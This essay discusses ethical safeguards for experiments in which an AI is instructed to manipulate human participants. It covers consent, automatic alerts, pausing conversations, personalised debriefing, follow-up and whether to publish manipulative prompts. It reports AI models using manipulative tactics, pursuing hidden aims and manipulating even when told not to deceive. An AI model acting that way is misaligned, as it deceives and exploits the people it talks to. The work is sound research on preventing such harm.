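Researchers still need people to measure the effects of manipulation, but simulations can make the human study smaller and safer. A team can use simulations to discard instructions that produce vicious replies, test its alarms, and find out what the AI does when a simulated participant begs it to stop. Researchers may also need fewer participants to retest each new model. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment on a second model with 115 people and found almost the same average change in belief as in the original 1,035. But a sample that small would probably miss a rare harm.

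### Replacing a confederate with a model

Unlike a scripted confederate, a model adapts to each person and can talk to thousands at once. It may also be more persuasive. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes researchers who found that leading AI systems out-persuaded "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit".

| Safeguard | With a human confederate | With a manipulative AI |
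|---|---|---|
| Outside review | A committee reads the plan and the script | Carries over, but the committee must also read test conversations |
| Screening | Questions before the study | Carries over, but must continue during the conversation |
| Consent | Participants agree to be misled | Needs to cover manipulation, use of personal disclosures and unpredictable replies |
| Limits on the treatment | The script sets them | The script fails, so researchers need limits on tactics and banned content |
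| Power to stop | Someone in the room ends the session | Needs automatic pauses and a person who can halt every conversation |
| Right to leave | Participants who are upset can walk out | Too weak by itself, because many participants notice nothing wrong |
| Debriefing | One explanation suits nearly everyone | Needs to deal with what the AI told each person |
| Follow-up | Useful but often left out | More important, because participants may use the same AI at home |
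| Protection of bystanders | Usually simple in a laboratory | Needs technical barriers if the AI can reach the internet |

### Review, screening and consent

An ethics committee can't judge an AI by its instructions alone. The model in Akbulut and colleagues' study sometimes used manipulative tactics even when it was instructed not to deceive anyone. The committee should therefore read a sample of simulated conversations, including the worst ones, before any participant talks to the AI.

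The committee's approval should also cover only one version of the model. If the developer updates it during the study, later participants are in effect meeting a different confederate. In a trial of an AI mentor for disadvantaged students, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, the researchers finalised the instructions beforehand, kept the model's settings fixed throughout and limited the length of its replies. A study of manipulation could do the same, and run a new pilot if the model changes.

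Screening protects some people, as it did in Burger's partial repeat of Milgram's experiment, but a questionnaire covers only a participant's condition before the study. Someone who passed it may later tell the chatbot that her marriage has just ended. Software can flag such messages for staff. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and none was serious enough to require a phone call, although the study had excluded people at higher risk.

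In a study of 3,000 people, the same rate would produce alerts for 240 of them. A small team could handle that many over several weeks but not in one afternoon, and an online study can fill up that quickly. Researchers should therefore admit participants no faster than staff can respond to the alerts.

Researchers also have to decide what the AI may do with personal disclosures. Murray's team is not known to have used participants' disclosures to protect them, and an AI study can easily make the same mistake, because everything a participant types normally goes straight to the AI. If someone mentions a bereavement, the software should pause the conversation before the AI can use it.

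Authorised deception remains the best basis for consent, but the form should say that the study may include attempts to influence participants' feelings, that the AI may use what they tell it, and that researchers will not have read every message beforehand.

### Fifteen hundred messages that nobody wrote

Suppose an AI instructed to manipulate people sends five replies to each of 1,000 participants. If 30.3% of the replies contain a manipulative tactic, as in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, participants will receive 1,515 manipulative messages that no researcher wrote or approved. If the tactics were spread randomly across the replies, about 84% of participants would receive at least one. They probably cluster in some conversations, so fewer people would receive any, but some of those people would receive several.

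At a rate of 8.8%, even an AI with only a hidden aim would send about 440 manipulative messages out of 5,000. A study can therefore expose hundreds of people to manipulation without anyone telling the AI to manipulate.

These totals are estimates, because an AI judge counted the tactics. On clear examples, the judge was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the tactics. If it did as well here, it would miss about 94 of the 1,515 messages. On a set of difficult examples, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. Even two researchers in Smith and colleagues' team agreed only moderately when they independently labelled 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them.

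Automated checks are therefore too unreliable to control exactly how much manipulation participants receive. They are better suited to blocking content that is easier to define and that the experiment doesn't need, such as threats, encouragement of self-harm, advice to stop taking medicine, and requests for passwords.

Researchers can also limit the AI's tactics. Smith and colleagues made their AI choose its tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply. It could use at most one tactic at a time, had to drop any tactic after three uses, and had to back off when a participant resisted. These limits partly replace the script, since they restrict the kind and amount of pressure even though nobody knows the exact words in advance. The software can also check the plan before the participant sees the reply, and it should check the reply too, because a model may not follow its plan.

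### What a clean pilot can show

Before the main study, a team might run a pilot of 300 conversations and find no serious incident. That is encouraging, but it can't rule out a risk of about 1%. If one conversation in a hundred went badly wrong, the chance of 300 clean conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something has not happened in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*.

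If the rate of harm were 1%, a study of 3,000 people would harm 30 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, the team would need a pilot of about 3,000 conversations in which nobody was harmed, as many as in the study itself. A pilot of a sensible size therefore can't show that a large study is safe.

The same calculation applies to trials of chatbots meant to help people. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 106 people who had depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. According to *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, the trial reported no adverse events (harmful incidents during the study), but with 106 people, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%. Gressel and colleagues reported no distress among the 22 people who texted a fake friend for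 a week, but a group that small can't rule out a rate of about 13%.

A count of zero adverse events also depends on how the researchers defined them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that none of the studies it reviewed explicitly defined an adverse event for a chatbot, and only two reported formally monitoring for them. A team that plans to manipulate people should write its definition before the pilot. It might include urgent contact with a clinician, a purchase outside the study, or distress that lasts more than a day. The last two won't appear in a transcript, so researchers would have to ask participants about them later.

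A pilot can't settle the matter, so the main study should grow in stages. The team could pause after 300 people, and again after 1,000, to review what had happened. If none of the first 1,000 conversations had a problem, the highest plausible rate of problems would fall to about 0.3%, or six people among the remaining 2,000. Simulated conversations can help estimate how often the AI writes something on the banned list, but not how often a real person becomes distressed.

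### Who is watching, and who can stop it?

Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers in the Therabot trial, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. One person can do that for about a hundred participants but not for several thousand. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of another mental health chatbot, two team members read transcripts twice a week. That may be often enough to notice someone growing dependent on an AI companion over a month, but a 20-minute conversation would be over long before anyone read it.

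Software therefore has to pause a conversation at once, and a person has to decide what happens next. Reasonable triggers include any mention of self-harm, a request that the AI stop, signs of strong distress, and a reply on the banned list. Some mental health chatbots respond to a crisis by giving the user a helpline number and carrying on. One called Clare goes further and blocks the user from continuing. A manipulative AI should always block the user too, because nobody in a crisis should be left talking to a system instructed to exploit their weaknesses.

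The team also needs rules for stopping the whole study. Milgram's experimenter could harm only one participant at a time, but everyone in an AI study talks to copies of the same model. If the model encourages one person to hurt themselves, it may soon encourage others, so the team should pause every conversation after a single case and understand the cause before resuming.

Researchers can reduce this danger by limiting how many people chat at once. If 1% of conversations go badly wrong and 1,000 people are talking at the same time, about ten conversations will go wrong before anyone can deal with the first. With a limit of 50 at a time, there will usually be one case or none. The study takes longer, but the conversations don't change. Someone outside the research team should also have the power to stop the study. In the Stanford prison experiment, Zimbardo ran both the research and the prison,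 so the decision to stop was left to someone who was taking part in the experiment.

### Leaving a conversation that seems helpful

Many of Milgram's participants wanted to leave, but Sabour and colleagues found that most people talking to a manipulative AI consider it helpful, so they often don't want to stop.

Even people who receive warnings rarely confront an AI. Smith and colleagues analysed 1,927 messages from participants who received on-screen warnings. In 40.5% of the messages, participants went along with the conversation without resisting, and in only 4.6% did they challenge the AI's motives. In eight messages, they told it to stop manipulating. The warnings still greatly reduced the AI's influence, so many of these people must have resisted it privately. But researchers can't rely on participants to complain.

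Many studies also make it awkward for participants to stop. Smith and colleagues, for example, required at least seven messages. A participant who wants to stop after four must either continue or abandon the study, and may worry about losing the payment. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their minimum prevented them from measuring when people would have left.

Researchers could let participants end the conversation early, go straight to the debriefing and receive full pay. They would lose some data, but they would learn how soon people end a conversation with a manipulative AI. The research team could also message participants halfway through to ask whether they want to continue. If people talking to an honest AI got the same message, it wouldn't reveal who was being manipulated. The AI should never be allowed to argue with someone who wants to stop.

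### Debriefing from the transcript

Milgram's participants all believed the same false thing, so a single explanation suited most of them. After a conversation with a chatbot, one person may believe an invented statistic about savings, and another may believe that her sister resents her. A standard page about the study's purpose corrects neither belief. Costello and colleagues solved much of this problem by using a second AI that worked from the full transcript.

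Smith and colleagues' interface included a one-page summary that could serve the same purpose. Participants saw it at the end of the conversation. It was laid out like a nutrition label and listed the tactics the AI had used and how many replies had advanced each hidden aim. It also described what a more honest assistant would have done.

A personal debriefing can be short, because the 1,000 people in the worked example received 1,515 manipulative messages, or about one and a half each. Researchers could show Dana the two messages in which the chatbot played on her fear of missing out, explain how they worked, and correct anything false in them. Because software misses some tactics, she should also be able to read the whole conversation and ask about anything else in it.

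Telling participants the truth may not fully undo the AI's influence. After Smith and colleagues revealed the AI's hidden aim, participants who had received no warnings during the chat still had a higher opinion of its advice than participants who had been warned. Both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had before the study. This caution might protect them, but it could also put them off useful advice. The debriefing should make clear that researchers had given this AI special instructions, without promising that other assistants have no hidden aims.

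### After the participant goes home

Milgram's participants did not encounter the learner again at home, but a participant in an AI study may use the same model that evening and ask about the investment it discussed with her in the study. The public version will probably have no instructions to mislead her, but it may agree with the opinion she held when she left the study. Researchers should tell participants which model they used and how its instructions differed from those of the public version.

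Researchers could also teach participants to resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who first role-played a language model going through its training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. At those odds, if the AI persuaded half of an untrained group, it would persuade about 37% of a trained one. Trained participants responded differently to ethical and potentially malicious requests, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. The training would have to come after a manipulation study, because giving it earlier would spoil the measurement. If the effect lasts, it might leave participants better protected than they were when they arrived.

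Researchers can follow up most closely with the participants who were most affected. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the typical person's belief hardly changed, but some people's changed a great deal. A team with 1,000 participants could send everyone a short survey a month later and phone the 50 whose beliefs had changed most. It should also phone anyone who set off an alert, because someone can be badly upset without changing their mind.

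### People outside the conversation

Most persuasion studies can protect outsiders by limiting the AI to exchanging text with the participant, so that it can't send an email or open an account. The researchers who tested the AI mentor for students did this by disabling internet browsing and outside tools. If a study needs the AI to search the web or make a purchase, researchers can build imitation websites and shops. The AISI hacking test showed the risk of giving an AI open internet access with nobody watching.

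Technical barriers can't stop a participant from acting on bad advice. An AI instructed to make a participant more dependent on it might suggest that her friends don't understand her, and she might stop answering their calls. Her friends, who aren't part of the study, would never know why. Sabour and colleagues avoided this by using an imaginary person's problems. Teams whose AI discusses participants' real lives should forbid it to advise cutting off or confronting anyone. They should also remove other people's names from transcripts before sharing them.

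### The people who read the output

The old codes contain little about the welfare of research staff, but these studies need people to read what the AI wrote. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, collected 5,401 labels from online workers to check their automated judge. Staff could read manipulative messages for weeks, while a participant may see only a handful, though readers who know they are looking for manipulation should be harder to mislead. Staff who monitor long conversations may also read about abuse or despair from people they cannot comfort.

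Most of the text in a study like Dana's is mild, and reading it is probably no worse than reading advertisements. But staff on studies of loneliness, romance or self-harm should know before they start what they may see, and be able to refuse some topics. They also need limits on their hours, someone to talk to, and a quick way to report that a participant may be in danger. Online workers are the least likely to get these protections, because they usually work alone for employers they never meet. Researchers should either give them only the milder material or hire them as staff with the same protections.

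### Which instructions to publish

Sabour and colleagues published the instructions they had given their manipulative assistants. They argued that other scientists need the instructions to check the work, and that withholding them would protect few people, because the list of psychological tactics they contained had little effect beyond that of giving the assistant a hidden objective. Shen and colleagues also published their instructions.

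That argument is convincing when anybody could write equally effective instructions in a minute, but less so when the details make a difference. Even in Sabour and colleagues' study, the list of tactics seemed to help when participants discussed purchases. The assistant with the list raised their ratings of the option it secretly favoured by 0.68 standard deviations relative to the neutral assistant, compared with 0.48 for the one without it. In the emotional scenarios the order was reversed, so the list gave no consistent advantage.

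To decide whether to publish its instructions to the AI, a team could compare them with a single sentence telling the AI to push a certain choice. If the longer instructions work no better, publishing them would barely help a swindler. If they work much better, the team should publish a description and share the exact wording only with researchers who have a good reason to see it. Complete secrecy would be a mistake because nobody could check the results, as happened with Rosenhan's unnamed hospitals. Either way, the team should tell participants in the debriefing what the AI had been told to do to them.

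### Can researchers protect people too much?

A manipulation study with every possible protection might find no manipulation, because its participants would be resilient people with nothing to lose, talking to a restrained AI that backs off when they object. Shen and colleagues, who avoided dangerous topics, acknowledge that their results may understate what manipulation can do when more is at stake. If a company treated a reassuring result as proof that its model was safe, the protections given to a thousand volunteers could lead to harm for millions of users.

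Extensive safeguards are also expensive. A large AI company can afford a clinician on call, staff to read transcripts and a month of follow-up, but a university team may not be able to. Strict requirements could therefore leave most of this research to the companies whose products it tests. Critics could add that people already talk to the same models every day without anyone monitoring them for distress.

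These are good reasons to match the protection to the risk. Dana's short chat about pretend money needs a tested model, an honest debriefing and a way to reach the researchers, but probably no clinician. A month-long study with an AI that learns what makes someone feel guilty needs nearly every safeguard discussed here. A researcher who instructs an AI to manipulate someone adds to the ordinary risk of using these models, so the case for protection holds even though people already use them unsupervised.

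The safeguards also conflict less with realism than they seem to. Barriers around the AI, automatic alarms, limits on simultaneous conversations, personal debriefings and follow-up calls cost money, but they hardly change what most participants experience during the chat. Warnings, screening and limits on tactics can change the results, but researchers can at least use simulations to see how much those limits alter the AI's behaviour.

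Some experiments would be unacceptable with any safeguard, such as testing whether an AI can talk a suicidal person out of seeking help. Researchers can study that question only by examining harm that has already happened, for example in conversations that users or their families choose to share.
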